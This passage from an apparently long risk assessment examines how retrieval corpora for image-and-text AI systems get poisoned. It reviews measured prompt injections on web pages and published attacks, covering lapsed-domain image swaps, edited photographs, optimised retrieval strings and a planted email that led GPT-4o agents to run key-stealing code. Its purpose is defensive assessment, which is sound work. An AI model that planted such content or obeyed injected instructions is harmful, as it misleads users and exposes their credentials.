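Operators' settings make a large difference here, especially to whether a crawler can visit any site or only chosen ones.

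| Question | Crawled and stored copy | List of image addresses | Live search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can add items? | Anyone with a website in an open crawl; in a restricted crawl, people who can post on a chosen site or buy its lapsed domain | Nobody can add an address, but the new owner of a lapsed domain can replace its pictures | Anyone whose page the search engine indexes |
| Do the pixels arrive unaltered? | Depends on what the crawler stores | Usually when downloaded, though the operator may then resize them | Depends on whether the model gets the original file or the search engine's copy |
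| Does the attacker control the accompanying text? | Yes on their own site; on an encyclopedia, only until someone changes it | No; the list fixes the captions | Yes on their own site |
| How many items can one attacker add? | As many as the crawler accepts | About 40,000 in LAION-400M for $60 at 2023 prices | Many pages, but few will rank highly |
| How long do they stay? | Until the operator crawls again or rebuilds the corpus, even if the source has been corrected | Until the operator replaces or deletes its copies | Until the page drops in the ranking or leaves the index, unless the assistant stores results |
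| Whose questions can they reach? | Those of everyone who uses that corpus | Those of everyone who uses a corpus built from the list, possibly at several companies | Those of anyone whose search returns the picture |

An operator who combines these methods has to account for each one. For example, a live-search assistant that saves its results for later questions also has a stored corpus.

### What researchers have found on live web pages

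Khodayari and colleagues looked for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of such instructions. After checking the matches, partly by hand, they confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million.

Site operators had written 80.6% of these instructions, often to disrupt or turn away AI crawlers. Another 17.6% were in material that third parties had supplied to a site, such as job postings and marketplace listings, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts by users. Outsiders had therefore placed instructions on only about 2 pages per million. This is the more relevant figure for a company that crawls chosen sites, since the owners of those sites presumably don't want to attack it.

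The instructions often stayed online for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues checked older copies of the pages in the Internet Archive and found that about two-thirds of those available from a year earlier already contained an injection. They also found injections less often on the 10,000 most popular domains than on less popular ones, which gives some support to restricting a crawl to well-known sites.

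They tested the instructions by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, with each page in four text formats. Small models given plain text complied most often, at 8%. Overall, the models complied in 81 of the 5,200 tests (1.6%), and the closed commercial models complied in 0.6% of theirs. The instructions were mostly simple and reused, and the tests measured only their effect on summaries, so these figures don't show what a skilled attacker could achieve or how an assistant with access to email and other tools would behave.

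In April 2026, Google published a scan of Common Crawl snapshots, each containing 2 to 3 billion pages. It searched for known phrases, classified the results with its Gemini model, and then had people review them. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so the increase could be from a very small base. The examples it labels malicious involve stealing data or deleting files, and it categorizes attempts to make assistants promote a business separately. Most attempts looked to Google like experiments or pranks, with little sign of the advanced techniques researchers have published. The scan didn't cover most social media because Common Crawl leaves it out.

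Both scans searched text, so they can't be used to estimate the number of poisoned images. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their scan would miss instructions inside pictures. They found one injection in an HTML image tag, but it was text in the page's code, not part of the image itself. About 70% of the injections in their wider collection, which included results from two other search services, were placed where a browser never displays them. Those instructions wouldn't appear in a picture of the page, so a page-image system would not pass them to its model.

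There appears to be no published survey of poisoned images on the live web. Researchers created the images in the existing collections. The 2,022 malicious images in *WAInjectBench* (2025), a test set for injection detectors, are either altered pictures or screenshots of web pages that the researchers had attacked.

Carlini and colleagues came closest to such a survey when they checked whether anyone had already used expired domains to swap images. They looked for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images. In CC3M they found one, whose new owner answered every image request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M they found 183 million changed images across more than 4 million domains. None of the few thousand domains they sampled, including the 700 with the most changes, appeared malicious.

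That check covered only pictures that had changed since the list came out. It couldn't find a picture that was false from the start, and its similarity test could have missed a small edit. A wider survey could use text recognition to find legible instructions in crawled images. Edited photographs would be much harder to count, because they have no telltale phrase to search for.

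## How many poisoned images published attacks use, and in how large a corpus

Without a count of poisoned images on live systems, an assessor has to rely on numbers from laboratory attacks. Researchers choose how many items to plant and how large a corpus to plant them in, and they usually express that choice as the poisoning rate:

*r* = *m* / (*N* + *m*)

*N* is the number of items in the corpus before the attack, and *m* is the number the attacker adds. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025), later renamed *MRAG-Corrupter*, describes an attack that added five image-text pairs to a corpus of 481,782. The poisoning rate, *m* / (*N* + *m*), was 5 / 481,787, or about 0.001%, and the attack succeeded up to 98% of the time.

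This attacker knew in advance what the user would ask and which picture the user would attach to the question. Most of the other 481,782 pairs presumably had nothing to do with that question, so they offered little competition. The result therefore doesn't show that one false item in 100,000 is generally enough to control a system's answers.

### Planting items one at a time or all together

Most of these attacks prepare separate items for each question, so the poisoning rate depends on how the researcher runs the test. With 125 test questions and one item for each, a researcher can plant one item at a time, removing it before moving on to the next question, or plant all 125 before asking any questions. The second method gives a much higher poisoning rate for the same attack.

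Ha and colleagues planted one image-text pair per question, and their smaller corpus had 229 items for 125 questions. Poisoned pairs made up 0.4% of the corpus (1/230) if they were planted one at a time, or 35% (125/354) if they were all planted together. The paper's overview diagram shows false pairs about several questions in a single knowledge base, which suggests they were planted together, though the diagram may simplify the experiment.

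The difference probably has little effect on retrieval, because an item written for one question seldom ranks high for another, but it has a large effect on detection. A reviewer who opened ten of the 354 items at random would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one false item, compared with about 4% if only one of 230 items were false. A supplier or marketplace seller also couldn't realistically make a third of a corpus false without being noticed.

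The formulas in *Poisoned-MRAG* put the pairs for all 50 test questions into one corpus. That makes 250 planted pairs, or about 0.05% of the corpus, which is fifty times the share for a single question. This is still small, so the choice matters much less here.

Liang and colleagues' notation gives each question its own poisoned corpus, which suggests that they planted one image at a time. If so, the planted image would make up 0.003% of their largest corpora, which held 30,000 images. If they had planted all 1,260 of their test images together, those images would make up 4% of the largest corpora and 56% of the smallest, which held 1,000 images before poisoning.

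The uncertainty is greatest for MM-MEPA, the caption-only attack in *Hidden in the Metadata*. The attack planted one false caption per question, but the paper does not state the size of the corpus. It took its questions from the same two collections as Ha and colleagues, using 230 from one and 2,511 from the other. If the corpora were also the same, with 229 and 2,115 items, and all the captions were added at once, false captions would have made up more than half of each corpus. The paper's mention of a "poisoned metadata pool" suggests this but doesn't prove it. The code for MM-MEPA, Vis-Poison and MM-PoisonRAG is public, and anyone quoting a poisoning rate from those papers should check the code first.

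### What the attacker controls when the question is known

The idea of planting a few items for each targeted question goes back to PoisonedRAG, an attack on text systems by Zou and colleagues. According to Liang and colleagues' summary, a few malicious texts in the knowledge base could make a language model give the attacker's chosen answer. Several attacks on image systems also assume that the attacker knows the question, but they differ in how much of the planted item the attacker can write.

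In *Poisoned-MRAG* the attacker controls both the image and the text. The user submits a picture with a question, such as a photograph of a building and a request for the date it was built, and the attacker has both beforehand. This makes it much easier to get the planted image retrieved, because the attacker can make it closely resemble the user's picture, and very few of the half-million other images will come as close.

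How realistic this is depends on where users' pictures come from. An attacker can get the same picture in advance if a pump manufacturer's customers paste in the product photograph from its website, but not if a technician takes a new picture of the pump each time. In the second case, the 98% figure is of little use to an assessor.

Liang and colleagues observe that in this attack, and in most other attacks on image-and-text systems, the false answer comes mainly from the text in the planted pairs, not the images. They say the same of Spa-VLM, a 2025 attack that also plants specially prepared image-text entries. A system that uses captions only for searching, and gives the answering model the image alone, would remove most of that false evidence.

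Ha and colleagues also let the attacker write both parts. Their best success rate was 56%, compared with 98% in *Poisoned-MRAG*. However, they planted one pair per question instead of five and used different questions and models, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences. The same planted pairs worked across four retrievers, so an attacker who didn't know which retriever a company used could still have a reasonable chance of success.

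For MM-MEPA, *Hidden in the Metadata* assumes a retriever that scores an entry on both its image *I* and its text *t*:

score(*q*, *I*, *t*) = α⟨**e**(*q*), **e**(*I*)⟩ + (1 − α)⟨**e**(*q*), **e**(*t*)⟩

Here **e** stands for an embedding, the angle brackets measure similarity, and α, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much the picture counts. Suppose that the planted entry reuses the genuine picture with a false caption *t*′. The picture contributes the same amount to both entries' scores, so the difference between them is

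(1 − α)(⟨**e**(*q*), **e**(*t*′)⟩ − ⟨**e**(*q*), **e**(*t*)⟩)

Unless α is 1, the entry whose caption better matches the question ranks higher. This gives the attacker an advantage, because they write the false caption for a particular question, while whoever wrote the genuine one didn't know what users would ask.

MM-MEPA's headline success rate of about 91% comes from an unusual setup in which the retriever, SigLIP, found the right image for only 15% of the questions in one collection even before the attack. The planted captions therefore had almost no competition. With three other retrievers, success on the same questions ranged from 37% to 53%. In the second collection, WebQA, SigLIP was the hardest retriever to attack, with a success rate of about 25%, compared with 52% to 67% for the other three.

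The researchers counted a success whenever the model's answer appeared in the planted caption, whether or not the retriever had returned that caption, so these are not end-to-end success rates. With CLIP as the retriever and BLIP-2 as the answering model, the reported success rate was 50%, although the retriever returned the planted caption for only 40.4% of questions. A short wrong answer could match a word in the caption by chance. The two percentages may also cover different sets of questions, because another reported success rate, 40.1%, can't come from a whole number of successes out of 230 questions.

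Rewording the questions without changing their meaning reduced MM-MEPA's success in the smaller collection by at most 4.5 percentage points. This makes the attack more worrying for a real system, because the attacker needed to anticipate what people would ask but not how they would phrase it. Other attacks may be less resistant to rewording, since it did weaken the text attack that Hu and colleagues tested.

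### An edited photograph with no control over text

Vis-Poison, published in August 2026, gives the attacker the least knowledge and control. The attacker knows the question and plants one edited photograph, but controls no text and doesn't know which retriever, captioning model or answering model the system uses. Liang and colleagues tested 1,260 such photographs, split equally among nine types of edit and between easy and hard questions. With 30,000 images in the corpus, between 40% and 65% of the attacks succeeded end to end, depending on the models and the collection.

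Those rates depend on both how often the search retrieves the edited photograph and how often the model then gives the attacker's answer. When CLIP searched 30,000 photographs from the COCO collection, it ranked the edited photograph first for 66.75% of questions. When GPT-5.4 received the edited photograph directly, it gave the attacker's answer 70.1% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 46.8%, close to 47.2%, the lowest end-to-end rate measured for GPT-5.4 with pixel search on that corpus. The two steps therefore seem to be nearly independent, so an assessor who has measured one rate on a real system can multiply it by a separate estimate of the other.

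Once the model had the picture, the success rate depended heavily on the type of edit. Changing a colour worked 86.9% of the time on average, replacing one object with another 83.0%, changing the number of objects 58.0%, and moving or turning an object 53.9%. Turning the handle on the factory's bypass valve is in this last group, so it is among the less reliable edits, and changing a warning light from red to green would probably be more dangerous.

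A model's own knowledge gave only partial protection. The six answering models gave the attacker's answer to 76.4% of the hard questions and 63.3% of the easy ones. When a model had answered a question correctly without a retrieved image, the edited photograph still changed its answer to the attacker's 62.4% of the time. Few models will know anything about one factory's pump, so questions about a company's own equipment probably resemble the hard group.

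The experiment favours the attacker because Liang and colleagues discarded edits that a checking model rejected, keeping 4,416 photographs from 6,046 attempts, or 73%. This is fair for an attacker with many possible targets, who can also discard bad edits and try again, but there may be no convincing edit for one particular question. When the researchers skipped the check on a sample of 180, GPT-5.4 gave the attacker's answer 60.0% of the time, down from 73.9%.

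The same model, Gemma 4-31B, also chose the wrong answers the attacks aimed to produce, checked the edits and judged whether each attack had worked. Human reviewers mostly agreed with its judgments of the final answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement was lower, at 0.73, on whether an edited photograph supported the wrong answer.

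### Planting items without knowing the question

An attacker who doesn't know the exact question can aim at a group of similar questions or at everything users ask. *PoisonedEye* extends its attack from a single question to a class of them, so one planted item might serve for every question about a type of object. However, *PoisonedEye* is the instruction-based attack that Liang and colleagues' text filter stopped every time.

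Ha and colleagues' second attack uses one planted item against every question, and it reduced the system's accuracy to 0%. That item made up 0.4% of one of their corpora and 0.05% of the other. Such an attack doesn't make the system give a chosen answer, and users would soon notice that every reply was useless. A false answer to one question about a valve could go unnoticed for much longer.

M3Att, the attack in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, is designed to cause believable errors without advance knowledge of users' questions. It targets systems in which a user submits a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, and the retriever finds similar images and their reports. The attacker needs a sample of the corpus, which the researchers argue somebody could obtain by querying the system. They sorted that sample into 40 groups of similar images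 and planted one entry for each group. Each entry paired a false report with an image whose pixels they had changed faintly to bring it closer to the group's typical image.

The researchers report a poisoning rate below 1% in every test. With 40 planted entries, that implies more than 3,960 genuine ones, since the total must exceed 4,000.

Promptfoo, a vendor that keeps a database of AI vulnerabilities, quotes a result from the paper's appendix for one collection of chest X-rays. At least one planted entry was among the top five results for 75.87% of queries. Five entries picked at random from a corpus that was 1% poisoned would include a planted one only 4.9% of the time, so the altered images were retrieved far more often than chance would predict. Retrieval success approached 100% when 8% of the corpus was poisoned, but in a corpus of several thousand entries an attacker would need to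 plant hundreds to reach that share.

M3Att had a smaller effect on answers, reducing performance on medical tasks by 8.78% on average, including queries for which the attack never reached the model. On one set of tissue images, GPT-5's score, adjusted so that guessing earns zero, fell from 69% to 49% under the attack when CLIP was the retriever. It was 30% among queries for which a planted entry was retrieved. Performance recovered when the researchers kept the altered images but restored the genuine reports, so the false text lowered performance once the pixel changes had got the entries retrieved.

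An attacker who did not know the question needed 40 entries instead of one to five, and the attack was less effective. The planted entries also had to be plausible for many patients, so they could not contradict the right answer to one specific question as directly.

### The published figures together

| Attack | Items planted | Corpus size | Poisoning rate | What the attacker controls | What the attacker knows | Reported result |
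|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Poisoned-MRAG* | 5 pairs per question | 481,782 | 0.001% for one question; 0.05% for all 50 | Image and text | The question and the user's picture | Up to 98% success |
| Ha and colleagues, targeted attack | 1 pair per question | 229 or 2,115 | 0.4% or 0.05% singly; 35% together in the smaller corpus | Image and caption | The question | Up to 56% success |
| *Hidden in the Metadata* | 1 caption per question | Not stated | 1/(*N* + 1) singly; possibly over 50% together | Caption or other metadata | The question and its right answer | 37–53% with three retrievers, up to 91% with SigLIP, in the smaller collection |
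| Liang and colleagues | 1 image per question | 1,000 to 30,000 | 0.1% to 0.003% singly | Pixels only | The question | 40–65% end to end at 30,000 |
| *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | 40 pairs for all questions | Over 3,960, from the stated rate | Below 1% | Pixels and report text | A sample of the corpus | 8.78% average loss of performance |
| Shereen and colleagues | 1 page image | Two document collections | 1/(*N* + 1) | Pixels | The models' internals in white-box tests | Worked in targeted and universal tests; universal attack weak in black-box tests |

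The results in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. A lower poisoning rate also doesn't mean a more powerful attack. The 0.001% rate for *Poisoned-MRAG* is 400 times lower than the 0.4% for Ha and colleagues, but the attacker in *Poisoned-MRAG* had the user's own picture to copy.

All of these rates can look small compared with the share of a corpus that an attacker could buy. Carlini and colleagues found that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of a large web image list, which is ten times the single-question figure for *Poisoned-MRAG*. However, the buyer would not have images matched to particular questions.

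### Only relevant images compete

As with the bicycle lamps, a planted image competes mainly with items relevant to the same question. A more useful figure than the poisoning rate is therefore the attacker's share of those items,

*s* = *m*(*q*) / (*n*(*q*) + *m*(*q*))

where *m*(*q*) is the number of planted items relevant to question *q* and *n*(*q*) is the number of genuine ones. One edited photograph of the feed pump beside three genuine ones gives a share of 25%. That isn't itself the chance of retrieval, since the four pictures don't match the question equally well.

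Adding unrelated images to a corpus can still make an attack somewhat less successful, because retrievers make mistakes. Liang and colleagues measured this by enlarging the corpus without changing the attack. With CLIP and photographs from COCO, the edited image ranked first for 88.65% of questions in a corpus of 1,000 images, 74.60% in one of 10,000 and 66.75% in one of 30,000. With a single planted image, a thirtyfold drop in the poisoning rate reduced retrieval success by about a quarter.

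The edited photographs faced much more competition on some questions than on others. If every question were equally difficult, and each added photograph had the same small chance of outranking the edited one, an 88.65% success rate at 1,000 images would fall to about 3% (0.8865³⁰) at 30,000. The actual rate was 66.75%, so most questions must have had almost no serious competitor in COCO, even among 30,000 images, while a minority had many. COCO would contain far more photographs similar to an edited image of a common object, such as a bus, than to one of a rare bird.

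The retriever and captioning model also affected success. In caption-based retrieval from the same 30,000 COCO photographs, success ranged from 57.2% with captions by Llama 4 Scout to 79.8% with captions by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Enlarging the corpus from 1,000 to 30,000 images made less difference, reducing success with Claude's captions from 92.8% to 79.8%. A better captioning model makes edited images easier to find as well as genuine ones.

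These tests probably left out the edited photograph's most important competitor, the genuine photograph. The questions came from WebQA and were often about one specific thing, such as the colour of the downspouts on a particular pub in Chester, or what Rembrandt is holding in a self-portrait. The corpora came from COCO and Flickr30k, which consist mainly of everyday photographs. Liang and colleagues describe adding the edited photograph to these collections, but never mention adding the genuine one. If they didn't, the edited photograph was the only picture of the Chester pub in the corpus, and the attacker's share of the relevant images was 100%.

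The edited photographs would have been close rivals to the originals. In a sample of 180 pairs, nearly 99% had a cosine distance below 0.2 under pixel search, and 88% did under caption search. (Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.)

The results for MM-MEPA suggest what might happen. In the smaller collection used by *Hidden in the Metadata*, each question had one genuine image-caption pair, and the retriever returned a single item. With CLIP, that item was the genuine pair for 57.4% of questions, the planted one for 40.4%, and something else in the corpus for only about 2%. With OpenCLIP, it was the genuine pair for 55.7% and the planted one for 43.5%.

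If an edited photograph also beat its original 40% to 50% of the time, CLIP's retrieval success for Vis-Poison would fall from 66.75% to between 27% and 33%, and end-to-end rates would fall in proportion. This estimate is rough because it borrows a result from a caption attack, and an edited photograph might do better or worse. The published rates of 40% to 65% should be treated as measuring what happens when a company has no genuine picture of its own.

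Many companies are in that position for some questions. A factory may have thousands of photographs of its main production line and none of the bypass valve behind the pump, and the total size of the corpus doesn't reveal such gaps.

Medical images are an exception. Chest X-rays look so alike that nearly every one in a corpus competes with the planted ones, whatever the query. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* gives this as the reason a few ordinary planted entries would seldom be retrieved. For such a corpus, the overall poisoning rate approximates the attacker's share of the relevant items fairly well. The same might be true of an archive of near-identical receipts or satellite pictures.

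### How many planted items fit into the top-k

The answering model receives *k* items. If an attacker has at least *k* relevant items, they could fill every place, and all the evidence the model receives may be false. If the attacker has only *m* items, fewer than *k*, at least *k* − *m* places go to items the attacker doesn't control, though those items may be irrelevant.

*Poisoned-MRAG* planted five image-text pairs for each question against a system that retrieved three. When the planted pairs ranked highest, any three of them were enough to keep everything genuine from reaching the model. The attack was less successful when only one of the five remained, which gives some support to removing duplicates and near-duplicates as a defence.

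Spare items also help if some of the planted ones fail to rank highly. Suppose that each planted item has a 40% chance of reaching the top *k*, and that the chances are independent. At least one of five would get there with probability

1 − (1 − 0.4)⁵ = 92%

Five similar pictures tend to rank high or low together, so their chances of being retrieved aren't independent. An attacker would gain more from five pictures that matched different wordings of the question than from five that matched the same wording.

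Most of the other targeted attacks used one planted item against a system that retrieved only one item (*k* = 1). The planted item had to rank first to be retrieved, but the model then saw no genuine picture beside it. Raising *k* would make retrieval easier for the attacker and the final step harder, and tests with *k* = 1 can't show which effect is larger.

In the WebQA tests in *Hidden in the Metadata*, the answering model, BLIP-2, often answered wrongly even when the system had retrieved a genuine relevant item. The system retrieved two items per question. With CLIP, a planted caption was among them for 89.1% of questions and a genuine relevant item for 52.8%, so both were present for at least 41.9%. The attack reduced BLIP-2's accuracy from 36.0% to 5.8%, but it reduced retrieval of genuine items only from 66.1% to 52.8%, so the loss of genuine evidence can't explain most of the drop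 in accuracy.

BLIP-2 dates from 2023, and a current model might handle contradictory evidence better. Liang and colleagues tested newer models on 180 questions for which the edited photograph had ranked first. The models gave the attacker's answer 70.6% of the time when they received only the top image, and 63.1% when they received the top three. But the other two images were probably unrelated COCO photographs, which wouldn't have contradicted the false one. A second picture of the pump, with the valve's handle in its proper position, might have lowered the rate much more.

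For a company that retrieves three or five images at a time, the number that a single outsider can supply matters more than the poisoning rate. If the company allowed only one retrieved item from each uploader or website, the attacker in *Poisoned-MRAG* would supply only one of the three images. The attacker could get around this rule by using several accounts or domains, and if no genuine image matched the query, the other two images would be irrelevant.

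## Whether laboratory success rates carry over to deployed systems

Researchers measured these success rates on systems they built themselves, so they chose the models, files and questions. Most deployed systems are probably harder to attack. But some laboratory choices, such as allowing the attacker only one planted image, lower the rates, so an assessor can't assume that every published figure is too high.

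### Attackers who don't know the models

Shereen and colleagues ran the fullest test of whether laboratory success rates carry over to deployed systems, planting a single page in systems that retrieve page images. They posted the first version of their paper in April 2025 and published the final version in a journal in 2026.

The experiments used one collection of 1,000 pages about artificial intelligence, with 100 questions, and another of 1,538 pages of restaurant companies' sustainability reports, with 52 questions. The retrievers were CLIP and two newer models, ColPali and GME, which work much better on document pages. Three small open models, each with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, answered the questions.

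In the white-box tests, the researchers made their faint pixel changes to a page irrelevant to every question. In other tests, they prepared the page for different models or asked a commercial AI model to draw one. For the first collection, the table shows how often the retriever ranked the planted page first.

| What the attacker targets and knows | CLIP | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question; knows both models | 100% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
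| Five similar questions, one false reply; knows both models | 80–88% | 12–20% | 20–24% |
| Two unrelated questions, two false replies; knows both models | 100% | 50–60% | 40–50% |
| Every question; knows both models | 90–98% | 0% | 0% |
| One question; prepares for several models, including the right ones | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| One question; prepares only for the wrong models | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One question; Gemini 2.5 Flash draws the page | 100% | 60% | 100% |
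| One question; GPT-5 draws the page | 40% | 20% | 40% |

Each white-box figure for one question comes from five attempts with different starting pages, so 60% means three out of five. In the second collection, the planted page ranked first in all of these tests, even with ColPali and GME. The lower figures in the first collection are therefore weak evidence that the newer retrievers are safer against an attacker who knows the models.

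The retrievers differed much more clearly under the universal attack, which aims at every question. The preprint stated that CLIP retrieved the planted page for every question. The journal version repeats this in its text, but the measured rates are 90% to 98% in the first collection and 71% to 73% in the second. GME never ranked the page first in either collection, and ColPali did so only in the second, for 4% to 5% of questions.

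Shereen and colleagues attribute this difference to how the retrievers arrange their embeddings. CLIP places questions in one region and pictures in another, so a picture moved close to the questions can outrank all the genuine ones. ColPali and GME mix the two, so no single spot is close to every question. ColPali's scoring rule also helps it resist the attack. When the researchers replaced its best-match rule with an average, the planted page ranked first for 25% of questions.

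CLIP is also poorly suited to documents. Before any attack, it ranked a correct page first for 21% of the questions in the first collection, compared with 67% for ColPali and 58% for GME. The universal attack's near-total success was therefore against a retriever that few companies would keep using for documents, although CLIP remains popular for photographs.

A page prepared for the wrong models never reached the top five results, and preparing it for several models at once didn't help unless the right ones were among them. The retriever never returned the page when the attacker knew only the answering model. An attacker who knew only the retriever got the page ranked first 76% of the time, but it had little effect on the answer.

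To judge that effect, the researchers gave the model only the planted page and measured how closely its reply matched the answer the attacker wanted, with 1 meaning an exact match. Pages prepared for the wrong models scored about 0.46, presumably because a false answer to a question resembles the true one, so a score near 0.46 indicates no effect. The pages that Gemini drew ranked well but scored 0.40 to 0.55, so they barely changed the answers. GPT-5's pages scored 0.63 to 0.88 but ranked first less often.

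The AI-drawn pages contained legible text, which the researchers think explains why some of them worked. The GPT-5 tests can't have been in the first preprint, because OpenAI released that model in August 2025. The tests also weren't purely black-box, since the published example request names the target's models and document collection.

The journal version describes black-box attacks on chosen questions as ineffective in its results section but successful in its conclusion. The figures support a view in between, because faint pixel changes failed completely against unknown models but legible false pages sometimes worked. The evidence on the universal attack is simpler, and Shereen and colleagues describe the systems as robust to it when the attacker doesn't know the models.

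White-box success rates for faint pixel changes are therefore much higher than an ordinary outsider would achieve. The gap is smaller for an insider who knows which open models the company uses. Shereen and colleagues also mention techniques for identifying a model from its answers. They didn't test closed commercial models or very large open ones, though they expect their attacks to work on larger models.

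The results for edited photographs need no such correction, because the attacker in Liang and colleagues' study knew nothing about the models. Planted text also transfers better than pixel changes, though unevenly. Hu and colleagues prepared text for three retrievers, and other retrievers returned it almost every time. Chang and colleagues prepared text for one retriever at a time. Text prepared for OpenAI's embedding model reached the top five results 74% of the time on average across the models tested, but text prepared for a small Qwen model reached the top five on OpenAI's model only 10% of the time.

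### Files that change on the way in

Attackers can prepare for processing that they can't see. Hu and colleagues, for example, trained a small language model to write the planted passages. During training, they cut each passage at a random point and rewarded the model according to how well the better half worked alone. The model learned to write passages that still worked after being split across two chunks.

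They then tested these passages in a system that cut documents into chunks of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. When Llama 3 8B answered questions about the Harry Potter books, their attack succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 54% for the best of four earlier attacks. Larger chunks weakened the new attack slightly because the short planted passage made up less of each chunk.

Those earlier text attacks succeeded less often than their published rates when the system split its documents. But an assessor who relied on these lower rates would underestimate an attacker who had prepared for splitting.

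How much of this applies to images depends on how the system processes them. If software reads the text in a scanned page and divides it into chunks, it can cut a planted instruction in two, so the finding applies directly. Page-image retrieval normally keeps the page whole, and a photograph usually gets one embedding or one caption. There are no chunk boundaries in these two cases, so the 88% and 54% figures can't serve as estimates for them.

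The general lesson probably does carry over, because images are also altered, for example by resizing and compression. These changes may defeat an attack that doesn't account for them, but an attack designed to survive them may still work. Qian and Kang's altered product pictures, for example, withstood heavy JPEG compression.

Shereen and colleagues didn't test compression or watermarking, which they leave to future work. Their success rates for faint pixel changes are therefore probably too high for a system that recompresses its files, but nobody yet knows by how much. The error is probably smaller for edited photographs, because resizing leaves them largely intact. Liang and colleagues' caption-based results already include the effect of turning each picture into text.

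### Questions that people actually ask

Chang and colleagues tested whether a retriever would return ordinary malicious text for natural questions. They used eleven text collections, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, took 100 questions from each and planted one text per question. None of the planted texts appeared in the top five results. Studies that simply place a malicious item in front of the model therefore greatly overstate what a careless attacker could do.

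The same researchers then added a short optimised string, usually about ten tokens long, to the start of each planted text. In seven of the eleven collections, the retriever returned the planted text almost every time. In two harder collections, it typically did so more than 80% of the time when the string was about 15 tokens long. The attacker needed paid access to the same embedding service, but not access to the corpus or the embedding model's internals. Preparing one text cost as little as 21 cents.

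An assessor should give both results equal weight. An attacker who knows which embedding service the company uses and can guess the question will probably get a malicious document retrieved, but one who writes the document without this knowledge will probably fail.

The attacker still has to guess the question, since Chang and colleagues prepared each text for a question they already had. The exact wording mattered less, as rewording the questions reduced retrieval by less than 10% in most collections, and preparing the text for several wordings removed the loss. Hu and colleagues found that rewording cut the success of earlier attacks by 40% to 50%, but of their own by only 7%.

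Shereen and colleagues also tested rewording with images, by having a language model rephrase the questions. CLIP and GME ranked the planted page first as often as before, while ColPali's rate fell from between 40% and 60% to 20%. To mislead the factory's technician, an attacker would therefore mainly have to predict that somebody would ask about the bypass valve, not how they would phrase the question.

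Some assistants also rewrite a question before searching. Chang and colleagues saw this often when they tested AI agents on a real archive of emails from the energy company Enron. In one task, an email that repeated the expected question reached the top five results only 56% of the time, but an optimised email still reached them every time.

In that experiment, the researchers took one employee's mailbox, generated ten questions about common topics in it and planted one email per question. In a system where several agents shared the work, a planted email made GPT-4o run code that stole login keys in 80% of trials (the abstract gives "over 80%"). When a single GPT-4o agent did all the work, the rate was 2% to 4%. The researchers suggest that the agent running the code never saw the email and trusted the code because it came from another agent.

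Another result from the same mailbox is more relevant to the risk of wrong answers. A planted email instructing the single agent to give a fixed answer worked at most 16% of the time with GPT-4o and 4% with GPT-4o-mini, even though the agent retrieved the email almost every time. In simpler RAG systems with open models, the same kind of instruction often worked nearly every time. Retrieval alone is therefore a poor predictor of harm. GPT-4o is now an old model, so neither the 80% nor the 16% describes a current assistant.

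Skipping retrieval doesn't always inflate a study's results. When the researchers gave the key-stealing email directly to the group of agents, without the optimised string or the question, it succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 80% for the email that went through retrieval. The success rate without retrieval varied widely between repeats, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

In one test by Chang and colleagues, the user searched with a photograph, but the planted item was text, so the result doesn't show that a planted picture would be retrieved. Edited photographs start out relevant to the subject, so their published success rates are probably only somewhat too high for natural questions. The rates are too high mainly because the attacker may prepare for a question that nobody asks.

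### Genuine evidence in the same results

In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the attack's success depended on how well the genuine documents matched the question, and the size of the collection had no visible effect. The researchers measured this match by the similarity between the question and the fifth-ranked genuine document, which a planted text has to beat to enter the top five. This similarity averaged about 0.64 in a collection of medical texts, where the optimised attack never failed. In MS MARCO, a large set of web passages, it averaged 0.75 for questions on which the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those on which it failed.

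Genuine items can also weaken an attack after retrieval. Shereen and colleagues prepared a malicious page for a system that retrieved one image, then tested it in a system that retrieved five. With CLIP, the average similarity between the model's reply and the one the attacker wanted fell from 1.00 to −0.05, so the attack no longer worked.

The researchers then prepared a new page for the five-image system, using 10% of the corpus to stand in for the other images the model would receive. Average similarity recovered to 0.57 with CLIP but stayed close to zero with ColPali and GME. The best attempt with CLIP matched the attacker's intended reply exactly. An outsider usually can't read a company's files to get such a sample, but might find similar pages elsewhere.

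The success of attacks that use faint pixel changes seems to depend heavily on what else the model receives. Edited photographs seem much less sensitive to this, since Liang and colleagues found only a small drop in success with three images instead of one. The extra images were probably unrelated, though. Published rates are therefore too high for subjects on which the company has good pictures of its own.

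For subjects on which it has none, the laboratory rates may be about right or even too low. Both image studies allowed only one planted image per attack. Shereen and colleagues expect that several would do more damage but would be easier to notice.

The type of corpus also matters. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) compared a computer security forum with Wikipedia articles. The attack planted a pair of texts that did harm only if the system retrieved both. Thornton counted the attack as a success if the system retrieved both texts for the target question and seldom retrieved either for harmless questions, because texts that appear often are easy to notice.

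In a first test with nine attacks per corpus, the target question retrieved both planted texts four times on the security forum and all nine times on Wikipedia, but the reported success rates were 11% on the forum and 0% on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia attacks failed because the planted texts used security terms that are rare in an encyclopedia, so harmless questions with any related word also retrieved them. A further 25 attacks on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles had 100% retrieval and 0% success. The 0% does not show that Wikipedia is safe, because an attacker who didn't mind being noticed would have got the texts retrieved every time.

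Thornton also tried three attacks on a copy of 156,777 public documents from a network security vendor. Texts prepared with the embedding model used for this corpus ranked first or second all three times. Texts prepared for another corpus and a different embedding model failed all three times, but the test can't show which mismatch stopped them. All of these results come from one independent researcher with small samples, and they concern only text.

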